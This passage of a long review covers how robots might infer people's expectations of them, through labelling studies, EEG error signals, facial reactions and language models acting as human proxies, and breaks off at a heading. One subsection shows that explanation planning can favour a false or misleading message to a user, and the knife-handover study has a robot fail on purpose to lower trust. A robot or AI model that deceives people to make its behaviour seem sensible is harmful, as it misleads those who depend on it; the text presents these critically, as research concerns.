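| Steps still inexplicable at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Score out of 4 on a quiz about the corrected facts | 2.6 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

The second row is the most informative. A conformant explanation is guaranteed to include every fact a participant needs, yet more steps remained puzzling. Participants probably missed the two facts they needed among others they already knew, which is consistent with the lower quiz scores.

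The researchers invented the user types, taught them to the participants, and trained the labelling models on simulated observers of the same types, so the study doesn't show that real users fall into types. A real supervisor who worries about both fences and puddles is partly a B and partly an E, and no labelling model fits them. Soni and colleagues want to drop the assumption of a fixed set of types in later work.

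The method also burdens the user, who has to label steps throughout the interaction. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) points out that asking people for frequent feedback is often impractical because it interrupts what they are doing. The original warehouse method avoids this because observers supply all the labels in advance, but it cannot detect when a new user is different.

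### Messages that need not be true

In the 2017 version of model reconciliation, the robot could not state anything that was false according to its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the labelling method does not require messages to be true, and they find the resemblance between useful explanations and lies "rather troubling". Suppose one user would accept the visit to Station 1 after two true messages, at a cost of 2, or after one false message saying that the chute opens only once the robot has stopped there, at a cost of 1. If both options are on the list, the program will choose the false message because its cost is lower.

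A designer can prevent this by generating every message from M^R, but a true message can still mislead. The inspection rule works on its own because people infer that the box is fragile. Suppose the robot is carrying an ordinary box to Station 1 because its battery is low, and the employee can't see the battery sign. Given the same true sentence, the employee would probably label the step "makes sense" and handle the box as if it were fragile.

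## Reading surprise from brain and body signals

With the labelling methods, people have to interrupt what they are doing to say which of the robot's steps look odd. Some researchers try to get the same information from people's involuntary reactions. If a robot can detect that its detour surprised a warehouse employee, it may learn that its estimate of M^R_h is wrong without anyone having to tell it.

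### What scalp electrodes record

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small voltage changes caused by currents in the brain. Most of what the electrodes pick up is unrelated to the robot, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of an event, such as a robot turning its head, and average them. Unrelated activity tends to cancel out, leaving the event-related potential.

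The P300 is a rise in EEG voltage about 300 milliseconds after something rare or striking, and researchers use it as a sign of surprise. The error-related potential follows an error that a person makes or sees. *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) describes it as the difference between the average responses to wrong and correct actions. It usually consists of a dip at about 200 milliseconds, a peak at about 300 and another dip at about 400. The peak comes at about the same time as the P300, so researchers cannot distinguish surprise from the recognition of an error by timing alone.

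A robot can't wait for hundreds of repetitions before reacting to a person's surprise. Suppose an error adds 5 microvolts to the brain signal, and unrelated activity varies by about 20 microvolts from one trial to the next. Averaging 100 trials reduces this variation to 20/√100 = 2 microvolts, so the error stands out. In a single trial, the error's effect is too small to distinguish from unrelated activity unless a program combines evidence from many electrodes and time points.

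### Detecting a reaction in a single trial

Ehrlich and Cheng tested such a program on 11 people. A white square appeared on the left, on the right or at the top of a screen, and participants pressed the matching arrow key. In one version, a cursor then moved towards the square or in a wrong direction. In the other, a small humanoid robot called NAO turned its head towards the square or away from it. The movement was wrong in 20% of trials in half of the blocks and 50% in the other half. Each person did 500 trials of each version.

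For each trial, the program did three things:

1. It took the voltage at 27 positions on the scalp and filtered out very slow and very fast changes.
2. It averaged the voltage at each position over nine overlapping windows between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the movement began, which gave 27 × 9 = 243 numbers.
3. It multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results and added a constant. The sign of the total, w·x + b, decided between "error" and "correct".

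The program learned the weights from other trials by the same person. It gave more weight to numbers that differed consistently between wrong and correct movements, and less to those that varied a lot whether or not the movement was correct. A few hundred trials are too few to estimate reliably how 243 numbers vary together, so the program also adjusted those estimates towards a simpler pattern.

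The classifier's average accuracy was 90.6% for the cursor and 69.0% for the robot. The researchers calculated that anything above 53.6% was better than chance. However, about two-thirds of the movements were correct, so a program that always answered "correct" would have scored about 67%. The separate rates for the robot are more informative than the average. The classifier recognized 66% of the wrong head turns and 71% of the right ones. Ehrlich and Cheng think the robot's movement produced a weaker signal because it is visually more complex than a cursor's.

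These rates would cause trouble in a workplace where the robot seldom surprises anyone. If 50 steps in 1,000 are surprising, the classifier will catch 33 of them and raise about 279 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine will be real.

It also has to be retrained for each task. When the researchers trained it on a person's responses to the cursor and tested it on the same person's responses to the robot, it caught only 35% of the wrong head turns. The robot would therefore need training data from its own task, with labels marking which actions the person found wrong. This brings back some of the labelling that the brain signals were supposed to replace.

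### The block-tower robot

In *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) at Arizona State University connected brain signals to a planning robot. They had factories in mind, where an employer could build electrodes into the safety helmets workers already wear. Their prototype used a commercial headset, the Emotiv EPOC+, and had two channels.

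In the first channel, a classifier monitored the raw signal from four electrodes at the front of the head and sent the robot a command whenever it recognised a sudden event. In a demonstration, a person stopped the robot's arm by blinking. This is useful for safety, but a deliberate blink is a command, so the robot can learn little from it about what the person expected.

A second task was closer to detecting surprise. The robot used lettered blocks to spell a word that the person had chosen, and the researchers looked for an event-related potential when it picked a wrong letter. They report mixed results, without giving an accuracy, and attribute them to the headset, which has no electrodes over the centre of the head, where the P300 is known to appear. They were switching to other headsets. Their explanation is plausible, but Ehrlich and Cheng had central electrodes and still reached only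 69% with a robot. Timing may also have been a problem. Chakraborti and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest obstacle to using these signals widely is the need to know exactly when an event happened. A head turn has a clear start, but a person might recognise a wrong letter at any point while the arm reaches for it.

The second channel measured slower changes in mood. The headset's software produces scores for stress and excitement, among other states. The researchers combined the two into a reward, with excitement counting as positive and stress as negative, and added it to the reward for the task:

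R = R^T + R^H.

Here R^T is the reward for completing the task and R^H is the reward computed from the person's mood. The robot had to build a three-block tower from six blocks of different colours. The blocks were interchangeable to the robot, but the person needed one of them for something else and would become frustrated whenever the robot used it.

Learning this from scratch with a person present would take far too long, so the robot first practised in simulation with R^T alone. It used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state. After about 800 rounds, it found the shortest solution, which took five steps. It then continued learning from those estimates, using the full reward and a person wearing the headset.

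Only a small penalty should be needed at this stage. Of the 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to stack three of the six blocks, 60 leave the person's block alone. These towers take no more work than the others, so the robot can avoid the block without doing its task any worse.

The robot tried new policies in response to stress, but the researchers had not solved some problems with getting the learning to converge. They had tested it with people only informally, using fellow graduate students. The robot attributed each signal to the action it was carrying out at the time, which probably made learning harder. Stress builds up and fades slowly, so some of the stress caused by taking the red block could be attributed to the next, harmless action.

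Even if the learning had worked perfectly, it would have taught the robot that the person wants the red block, which is part of M^H. Someone who has watched the robot take the block ten times is still annoyed the next time, despite fully expecting it.

### Watching robots spill and drop things

A group in Freiburg tested whether observers' EEG can reveal a robot's errors in more natural tasks. In *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a robot arm that poured orange juice into a cup or spilled it on the table. Other participants watched a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot try to pick up a ball. Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017) later applied a deep neural network to EEG from the same tasks in *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*. Random guessing would be right half the time on each task.

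| Task | People analysed in the first study | Accuracy, older method | Accuracy, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring juice | 5 | 62% | 75% |
| Picking up a ball | 11 | 53% | 62% |

Welke and colleagues mention 80% as a benchmark for error signals good enough to improve most brain-controlled devices. Neither task reached it on average, although the researchers used 128 electrodes in a shielded cabin and sessions lasted five hours or more.

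The better result for pouring may come from the visual difference between a spill and a full cup, rather than from participants judging that something went wrong. Behncke and colleagues found that the network relied mainly on signals over the visual areas at the back of the head. Each participant also saw each of the ten pouring videos at least 72 times, so the spills were unlikely to be surprising in later showings.

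*The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals* (Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2018) used the ball-grabbing task to compare robot designs. The network recognised failures with a median accuracy of 64.8% for the humanoid and 64.0% for the other robot, which was not a significant difference. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a difference of a few points, but it found no evidence that a robot must look human for its errors to be detectable in EEG. The network was much better at identifying which robot the person was watching, averaging 78.3% accuracy. EEG evidently contains a lot of information about what someone is looking at, and a classifier trained to detect errors may use that information instead.

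### Mismatched expectations in an exoskeleton

Kumar, Mitra and colleagues (2025) controlled people's expectations more directly in *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*. Participants wore a robot that moved towards an object when they imagined reaching and stayed still when they imagined resting. If they failed to sustain the right mental state, the robot did the wrong thing. The researchers knew what each person was trying to do, so they knew which movements went against that intention.

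They detected these mismatches in eight people with a classifier that needed no error data from the person it was tested on. The average area under the curve was 0.77, where chance is 0.5, meaning that a randomly chosen mismatch received a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct movement 77% of the time. This eases the calibration problem that Ehrlich and Cheng found, at least between people doing the same task. But the signal does not show how the person explains the mismatch. One user might think they lost concentration, while another might think the exoskeleton ignores weak commands. Only the second user has formed a new belief about the robot.

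Detection will probably be harder in real workplaces. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* that classifiers do worse when sight, sound and touch give conflicting information about what happened.

Researchers have also returned to using brain signals as a reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) takes EEG from 12 people who had watched a robot violate their expectations and turns it into simulated feedback for a learning robot. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) does something similar with a simulated arm among obstacles, repeating the training with a separate decoder for each of the 12 people. Recorded signals make long training runs possible (250,000 steps in the second paper), but they can't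 show how a person's expectations would change as the robot improved.

### Faces, gaze and posture

Cameras are more convenient than electrodes, and people often react visibly to a robot's mistakes, for instance by frowning, looking up or leaning away. The ERR@HRI research competitions give teams shared data for detecting such reactions. The first, in 2024, used data on the faces, speech and posture of 23 people who talked to a robotic well-being coach.

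The second edition, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes between errors where the robot departs from its design and errors where it departs from the user's mental model of how it should behave, a distinction that matters for M^R_h. A robot that talks at length, as designed, may still depart from the user's mental model. In 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and a social robot or voice assistant, annotators marked 414 departures from the design and 224 from the user's mental model.

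The annotators could not see anyone's mental model, so they counted an error of the second kind whenever a user interrupted to correct the robot. This count misses users who were surprised but said nothing. Users also did not react to every error of the first kind, so a lack of reaction is weak evidence that the robot met their expectations.

The organisers' classifier used facial movements, head position, voice and words. On five new users, it detected 29% of the second kind of error and raised 97 false alarms. The 29% is consistent with 9 detections out of 31 errors, in which case fewer than one alarm in ten was correct. Its 97% accuracy on three-second windows means little, because only about 3% of them contained an error. Two teams beat this baseline.

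The third edition, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), released raw webcam video that people had recorded at home or elsewhere. One task was to tell from the faces of 45 viewers whether they were watching a failure, and the organisers' baseline did barely better than chance. In the other task, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well. The label was the person's expectation, which is closer to a mental model than a record of what the robot did would be. The baseline's area under the curve was only 0.564, from clips about two seconds long. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one track.

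Better sensors and personal data may help. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed 25 people from below the chin with a camera worn around the neck while they watched robots and humans succeed or fail. A classifier using this footage was right 65.8% of the time for new people, compared with 60.6% for one that used facial movements, gaze and head position from an ordinary camera. When it trained on 5% of a person's own data, it was right 84.7% of the time on the rest. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the 5% at random, so moments from the same reaction could be in both the training and test data.

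### Surprise, disapproval and startle

A robot should respond differently to different reactions. If its detour surprised the nurse in the hospital corridor, it should explain the detour. If the nurse expected the detour and disliked it, explaining it won't help, and the robot may need another plan. If the nurse jumped because the robot's arm moved suddenly, it should move the arm more slowly.

None of these experiments set out to separate the three. In Ehrlich and Cheng's study, a wrong head turn was both unwelcome and unexpected. In the blocks where half the turns were wrong, participants soon had good reason to expect errors, so a reaction there would suggest disapproval more than surprise. Comparing those blocks with the 20% blocks could have shown how much each contributed, but the reported accuracies combine the two kinds of block. The researchers leave open what happens when a robot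 surprises people without making an error, by doing the right thing at an unexpected moment, as in the robot's detour in the corridor.

Context can rule out some explanations for a person's reaction. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system that monitors a person's face and speech while a robot arm helps with a task. It ignores any reaction unless the arm is moving or has moved in the past three seconds. This filters out many reactions to other things in the room, but not a startled response to the arm itself.

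If the robot detects a reaction, it pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" In a study with 28 people, half used this system and half had to report errors themselves. The system registered errors about two seconds sooner on average, both when people assembled a bench with the robot and when they had it pack boxes. Reactions led to 38.5% of its detections in the first task and 53.8% in the second, and users reported the other errors.

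The questions also affected what people believed about the robot. Participants did not mind false alarms. One had the impression that the robot asked only when it was unsure of what it had done, when in fact it asked because of the person's face or words.

### One signal, two mental models

Suppose the robot in the hospital corridor comes to a junction on its way to the storeroom. The direct route past the wall is straight ahead, but the robot turns left onto the detour to protect its arm. The nurse's EEG cap records what looks like an error-related potential.

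At least two mistaken mental models fit this signal. The nurse may know the robot is going to the storeroom but not that its arm could hit the wall, and so expect it to go straight on. Or the nurse may know about the arm but think the supplies are for the pharmacy, on the right. The nurse may also have expected the left turn, in which case the signal is a false alarm. The table uses assumed starting probabilities for the three cases and the detection rates from Ehrlich and Cheng's robot task.

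| What the nurse believes | Before the signal | Chance of a signal | After the signal | After the answer "the storeroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the storeroom; no problem with the arm | 50% | 66% | 56% | 85% |
| Going to the pharmacy; the arm might hit the wall | 30% | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Going to the storeroom; the arm might hit the wall | 20% | 29% | 10% | 15% |

The signal makes it less likely that the nurse has understood everything, but the odds between the two false beliefs stay at 5 to 3, because the signal is equally likely under both. If the robot responds by explaining about its arm, there is about a one-in-three chance that the nurse already knows about the arm and has the wrong destination in mind. Asking whether everything is going to plan wouldn't help, since the nurse would say no in both cases. The robot should ask which room the nurse thinks it is going to. It can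 then explain about the arm if the nurse says the storeroom, or correct the destination if the nurse says the pharmacy.

Without a signal, the probability that the nurse had understood everything would have risen only from 20% to 34%, so the nurse would still probably have been puzzled.

A robot could narrow down its supervisor's type without asking a question by treating each of a series of reactions as a noisy label. In the disaster example with five types of supervisor, one spoken label that was right 98% of the time raised the probability of a type from 20% to 92%. A brain signal with the rates in the table would raise it to 36%. Passing 92% would take five such signals in a row, each at a step that puzzles only that type, even if their errors were independent.

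A robot can also make a statement and read the person's reaction to it. In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019) showed 11 people pairs of videos of a robot arm taking different paths, followed by a statement such as "Path 1 was better than path 2", which might be false. Participants judged the paths against one that the researchers had shown them. The researchers could identify the better path 63% of the time from EEG recorded during the videos, 76% from EEG recorded just after the statement, and 78% from both. Participants identified it 92% of the time by pressing a button, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

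A reaction is therefore more informative when the robot knows which claim the person is reacting to. In the corridor, the robot could display "I am going to the storeroom" and look for an error signal. That signal would suggest that the nurse had expected another destination. But the nurse would also learn from the display where the robot was going.

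## Language models predicting trust and approval of robots

Labels, joystick commands and brain signals must all come from people responding to the robot. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, might let a designer do without these responses, because the text already contains a great deal about how people react. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) tested this idea on two models released in 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's much smaller FLAN-T5. They used both models zero-shot, meaning without training them on people's judgements of robots.

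### From a scene to a spread of answers

A program first turns the scene into a prompt containing the instructions that people received in the original study, what has happened so far, the surroundings and the robot's action. One prompt describes a living room with six people, four of them in a group with a radius of 0.92 metres. The question that follows is whether it is socially appropriate for the robot to vacuum in the direction it is facing, with five possible answers from A, "very inappropriate", to E, "very appropriate".

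The language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Because each answer has a one-letter label, the program can look up the probabilities of the five letters. Suppose they are 2% for A, 8% for B, 10% for C, 60% for D and 20% for E. The program treats these as the shares of people who would choose each answer. If A is worth 1 point and E is worth 5, the predicted average is 3.88.

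That interpretation is an assumption. A probability of 60% for D could mean that 60% of people would choose D, or that everyone would choose the same answer and the model assigns a 60% chance to that answer being D. The token probabilities would be the same in both cases.

### Three datasets

Zhang and Soh compared the two models with a purpose-built model on each of three datasets. In MANNERS-DB, 15 people rated how appropriate a robot's action was in each simulated household scene. In Trust-Transfer, people rated their trust in a robot on several tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated their trust again. The models had to predict the second ratings. The third dataset, SocialIQA, has questions about social situations involving only people.

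| Dataset | Error measure | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5 | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | Root mean square error, five-point scale | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | Mean absolute error | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | Share of wrong answers | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

Without any training on these tasks, text-davinci-003 roughly matched models that other researchers had built for them. On MANNERS-DB, the purpose-built model did better for actions in a particular direction (0.664 against 0.695) but worse for actions in a circle around the robot (0.876 against 0.787).

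The researchers also reduced each MANNERS-DB rating to "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Text-davinci-003 then agreed with the majority 73.3% of the time, and the human raters did so 73.6% of the time. Both figures are only slightly above the 72.5% that a program would have scored by always answering "acceptable", because the scores for individual actions imply that the majority found the robot's action acceptable in 580 of the 800 cases. A rule that rejected all vacuuming, mopping and carrying of big objects, and accepted everything else, would have scored 79% without using any information about the scene. I chose that rule with hindsight, but most people could have guessed it.

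The model did worst on vacuuming and mopping. It accepted mopping in 92 of 100 scenes, while the majority of raters accepted it in 44. Across the two actions, it accepted 89 cases that people had rejected. In 56 of these, the robot was clearly about to enter someone's personal space, for instance because a person was standing where it would clean. The researchers asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone's space, and both were wrong all 56 times. When prompted to reason step by step, text-davinci-003 got 15 of the 56 right. In one wrong answer, it stated that the nearest person was 0.53 metres away and that the working area extended 2 metres, then concluded that the robot would not intrude.

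Prompt wording also affected accuracy. In the Trust-Transfer test, FLAN-T5 tended to repeat the person's first trust rating, apparently because the prompt listed the earlier questions and answers in the same format as the new question. When Zhang and Soh described the earlier ratings in ordinary sentences, FLAN-T5's error fell from 0.211 to 0.165, while the larger model's error hardly changed. They could compare the wordings because they had people's real answers, but a designer who uses a language model to avoid collecting such answers would not know which wording was better.

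The larger model also predicted too little disagreement. The researchers divided the entropy of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 means both varied equally. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. FLAN-T5 scored 1.28, while the larger model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.47 for circular actions and 0.59 for directed ones. Its reported overall score of 0.645 is higher than both, which is impossible for an average, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. A robot that relied on the larger model would too often conclude that everyone felt the same way about its vacuuming.

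### Clearing a table

Zhang and Soh tested whether such predictions are good enough to plan with, using a task from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018). A robot and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot chooses an object, and the person either lets it continue or steps in. The team earns 1 point for each bottle the robot clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass. If the person steps in, the score doesn't change. In Zhang and Soh's version, the robot never drops anything, but the person doesn't know that.

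Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to learn a model of how trust changes after each success or failure and how it affects whether people step in. Their planner starts with the bottles, which people will let the robot handle even if they don't trust it much, and leaves the glass until trust has grown. Zhang and Soh replaced this learned model with a language model. Before each move, a program gives the language model a description of what has happened so far and prompts it to predict what the person will do if the robot reaches for a given object. Suppose the predicted chance that the person will step in for the glass is 60% at the start and 35% after four successes. The expected reward for the glass then rises from 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.65 × 3 = 1.95, so it is better to wait.

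In 10,000 simulated runs, the best version with text-davinci-003 scored an average of 6.17 out of a possible 8 points, and the simulated person intervened over the glass 35.2% of the time. The planner by Chen and colleagues had the same results on both measures. The weakest version, which used FLAN-T5, scored 5.94.

The language model thus replaced data from 222 people, but the task was fairly easy. If the bottles are interchangeable, there are only 20 possible orders for clearing the table. Even quite inaccurate predicted probabilities can lead to the best order, as long as they show that people worry most about the glass and relax after a few successes. The people in this test were also simulated, presumably with the trust model that Chen and colleagues had already learned.

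### Passing a knife

The second planning test involved 65 people, who watched videos of a robot arm and chose what to do at each step. They imagined washing up while the robot passed them a spatula, a whisk, scissors and a knife. They earned 1 point for a good handover, lost 1 for a bad one, and got none for fetching an object themselves. They didn't know that the robot would always drop the knife, which would lose them 10 points.

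Here the robot needed people to trust it less. It could deliberately hand over the scissors dirty end first, which lost a point but warned the person about its abilities. A planner that used text-davinci-003 chose to do this whenever a person had accepted both the spatula and the whisk. The comparison robot did not account for trust and passed everything as well as it could, with the knife last.

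| | Comparison robot | Robot with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot pass the knife | 21 of 33 (64%) | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| Average score | −4.24 | −1.88 |

The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Of the 20 people who saw the robot fail with the scissors, 18 fetched the knife themselves, compared with 1 of the 15 who saw it pass the scissors properly.

Seven of the nine people who still let the robot pass the knife had reasons that the language model missed. Five of them had fetched the whisk themselves. The planner inferred low trust from this and offered the knife next, predicting that they would refuse. All five accepted, explaining that the knife had a handle like the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder to grip. The other two had seen the robot fail with the scissors but thought scissors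 were too different in shape from the knife for that failure to be relevant. People were judging how well the robot could grip each object, but the prompts gave only the objects' names.

The study shows that deliberately lowering trust worked better than ignoring it, but not that the robot needed a language model, because Zhang and Soh did not compare it with a simple rule such as "fail once before offering the knife". The robot also replaced one false belief with another. People had wrongly thought that it could pass a knife, and afterwards many of them probably thought that it couldn't pass scissors. In model reconciliation terms, the missing fact was that the robot drops knives. Zhang and Soh mention telling people such facts as an option for later work.

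### Trust and approval are not expectations

The language models predicted two kinds of judgement about robots, trust and approval. Trust in a robot's ability to do a task is a belief about the robot, so it belongs to M^R_h, but it reduces that belief to one number. Approval mostly reflects what people want, which is part of M^H. In the planning tests, the models also predicted a human action, namely whether a person would step in.

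Ratings of trust and approval don't show which action a person expects from the robot. A nurse might rate the supply robot 7 out of 7 for reaching the storeroom and still expect it to go straight past the wall. The nurse might also call the detour "very appropriate" because it is in nobody's way, yet have no idea why the robot is taking it. To predict what the nurse expects, a model would have to compare the routes the nurse thinks are open to the robot and estimate which one the nurse thinks it will take. Explicable planning and model reconciliation need that comparison, which a rating of a single action doesn't provide.

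A later test came closer by including ratings of surprise. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave language models the questions from three earlier user studies. GPT-4's ratings of how surprising various robot behaviours were had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same ranking. However, people find some behaviours more or less surprising from a robot than from a human. GPT-4's predictions of those differences had a correlation of only 0.03 with the real ones, because it tended to give the robot and the human the same score. Its ratings may therefore reflect which events are unusual, but not what people believe about robots in particular.

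### Results with newer models

GPT-4 also ranked ways for a robot to respond to a problem, such as apologising or asking for help, much as people did (an average correlation of 0.82). But it was too positive, rating simple announcements of what the robot was doing or about to do 1.8 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. GPT-4 made these ratings from written descriptions, but a robot in a corridor has camera images. When the model was given video frames and dialogue instead, the correlation fell to 0.57, and it described only half of the videos correctly.

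*GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2023 method on a larger version of MANNERS-DB, with 3,000 scenes and three robots. This time the purpose-built model, a small network trained on people's ratings, had a lower error than GPT-4o, at 1.21 compared with 1.37. Even FLAN-T5 had a lower error, at 1.30, although GPT-4o better predicted which actions people would rate higher. These errors are not comparable with those of 2023, partly because each scene had about three raters instead of 15. Adding the raters' own explanations, such as a concern about safety, reduced the error to 1.10, but a robot would have to ask people for those explanations first.

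The most recent robot test is *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work at the company Xdream Robotics. They asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 household situations and put the same questions to seven recent language models, each under 16 personality descriptions. GPT-5.6-sol's most common answer matched a person's first choice 41% of the time and was an action that person had explicitly rejected 12% of the time. Because people disagree, even the most popular human answer to each question would match only 49% of first choices. When the questionnaire repeated a question, only 43 of 99 people made the same first choice again.

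By that standard, the model's single best guess was good, but the spread of answers was still too narrow, as it had been for text-davinci-003. With equal numbers of responses, people chose 4.68 different actions per situation on average, while the models chose between 2.06 and 3.46, even with assigned personalities. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, deal with disagreement by training on each person's own ratings, about 21 per person in one dataset. They report more accurate predictions, but their method requires the human data that a zero-shot model was meant to replace.

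Language models also have difficulty judging feelings that people don't express. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had five models read 25 conversations between older adults and a robot and estimate how each person had felt. The models' estimates of enjoyment correlated with people's own reports at 0.46 to 0.72. Their estimates of comfort, which the researchers scored as the opposite of finding the conversation strange, correlated negatively, at −0.44 to −0.67. The researchers think the models mistook engagement for comfort. Accidentally reversing the scale could produce the same pattern, but the results of a small live trial fit their explanation. Four people rated the strangeness of talking to a robot at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the robot's language model estimated it at 1.25.

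Research outside robotics has found similar problems. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used token probabilities to predict whether people would rely on an AI system's answer or look it up themselves. They asked each question twice with the options swapped, to cancel any preference for the letter A or B. Their most accurate model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Another had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates but was off by 30.9 points, so its predictions showed roughly when people rely on an answer more, but not how often they do. Both were open models from 2024, well behind today's best. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users of software agents with 451 real people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and gave more positive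 feedback. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reran studies of human behaviour and found that larger models did not reliably come closer to people's results.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two more cautious uses of simulated answers. Researchers can use them to decide which designs to test on people, or combine many of them with a smaller human sample that corrects their bias. For a robot, the first use would mean shortlisting actions that might alarm people and then testing those. Doğan and colleagues' results suggest that the second may add little once enough human ratings are available. When they trained a network to correct GPT-4o's scores without using explanations, the error fell to 1.21, the same as for the small network that used no language model.

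## Language models judging whether an observer would understand a robot

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked language models about people's expectations of a robot rather than their trust or approval. Their robot describes its plan in words to a language model, which acts as a proxy for a human observer, and asks whether a person watching would find the plan explicable. If the proxy were reliable, a robot could check any plan before carrying it out, and nobody would have to write M^R_h by hand or collect labels.

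The proxy has to judge the plan as the observer would, even if the observer is wrong about the robot. Verma and colleagues call this second-order theory of mind, because the language model has to reason about what a person believes about the robot. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also requires planners that try to make a robot's goal clear to evaluate plans from the viewpoint of someone whose model of the robot may be inaccurate.

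### Twenty situations

Verma and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo in autumn 2023. They took five settings from earlier research: the Fetch robot, a rover on a grid, a grid where a designer can place obstacles, a search-and-rescue building, and a port where a robot loads crates. In each setting, they wrote one situation for each of four kinds of behaviour. The four situations for Fetch are below, each with the answer the researchers consider correct.

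| Behaviour | What it means | What Fetch does | Official answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The robot does what the observer expects, given its goal | Tucks its arms, lowers itself, picks up a block and takes it to location 2 | No | 30% |
| Legible | The observer can tell which goal the robot has | May be going to a location on the left or one on the right; picks up the block and takes one step left | Yes | 90% |
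| Predictable | The observer can tell how the robot will go on | Can reach its one destination by a left or a right path; picks up the block and takes one step left | Yes | 80% |
| Obfuscatory | The robot's behaviour hides which goal it has | Has two possible destinations, both 10 steps away; moves so that both are 7 steps away | Yes | 80% |

In the legibility situation, Fetch and the block are at location 1, with location 2 to the left and location 3 to the right. The robot has to take the block to location 2 or 3, and the observer doesn't yet know which. It "picks block b1 and takes one step left". The step brings the robot closer to location 2 and further from location 3, so an observer who assumes that the robot doesn't waste steps can rule out location 3. The prompt defines a partial plan as legible if the observer can identify the goal, so this plan is legible and the right answer is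 yes. A second question offers three possible reasons, and the right one is that the robot has made location 2 the clearer goal.

### What people answered

The researchers recruited 100 people online, 20 for each setting, who read the same descriptions and answered the same questions. Averaged over the five settings, people gave the official answer 80% of the time for legibility, 83% for predictability and 75% for obfuscation, but only 44% for explicability, which is worse than guessing.

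The Fetch situation shows why that matters. According to the official answer, an observer would find the tucking and crouching unnecessary. A designer would reach the same answer from the hand-written M^R_h that Chakraborti and colleagues used in 2017, in which Fetch can move without tucking its arm. But 14 of the 20 participants said they would find the plan explicable. Perhaps they assumed a robot has some reason for folding itself up before driving.

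A human proxy should be judged against people's answers, even where they differ from the official ones. The robot needs to predict whether the person in front of it will be puzzled, and the official answers are the researchers' estimate of that. A proxy that reproduced them perfectly would give the robot only a designer's guess. In the Fetch situation, such a proxy would have the robot explain its arm to 20 people, though 14 of them had seen nothing odd.

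However, these answers are an imperfect record of what observers think, because participants were told things a real observer wouldn't know and had to answer as if they hadn't been. In the rover's explicability situation, the observer expects the robot to take five moves, three down and two right. The robot takes seven because of blockades the observer doesn't know about. In M^R_h the plan is two moves too long, so it is inexplicable. Yet 8 of 20 people, who had just read about the blockades, called it explicable. Participants in the search-and-rescue version likewise read that the nearer medical kit is too heavy for the commander, then had to judge the robot's choice of the other kit as if they didn't know this.

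People may also have leaned towards "yes". There are 16 yes-or-no situations if we leave out the grid with movable obstacles, where most questions ask people to choose between two layouts. The official answer is "yes" in 12 of them and "no" in the four about explicability. People said "yes" 80% of the time in the 12 and 59% of the time in the four. They distinguished the two groups of situations somewhat, but a general tendency to say "yes" would explain much of their low score on explicability.

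### How closely GPT-4 matched them

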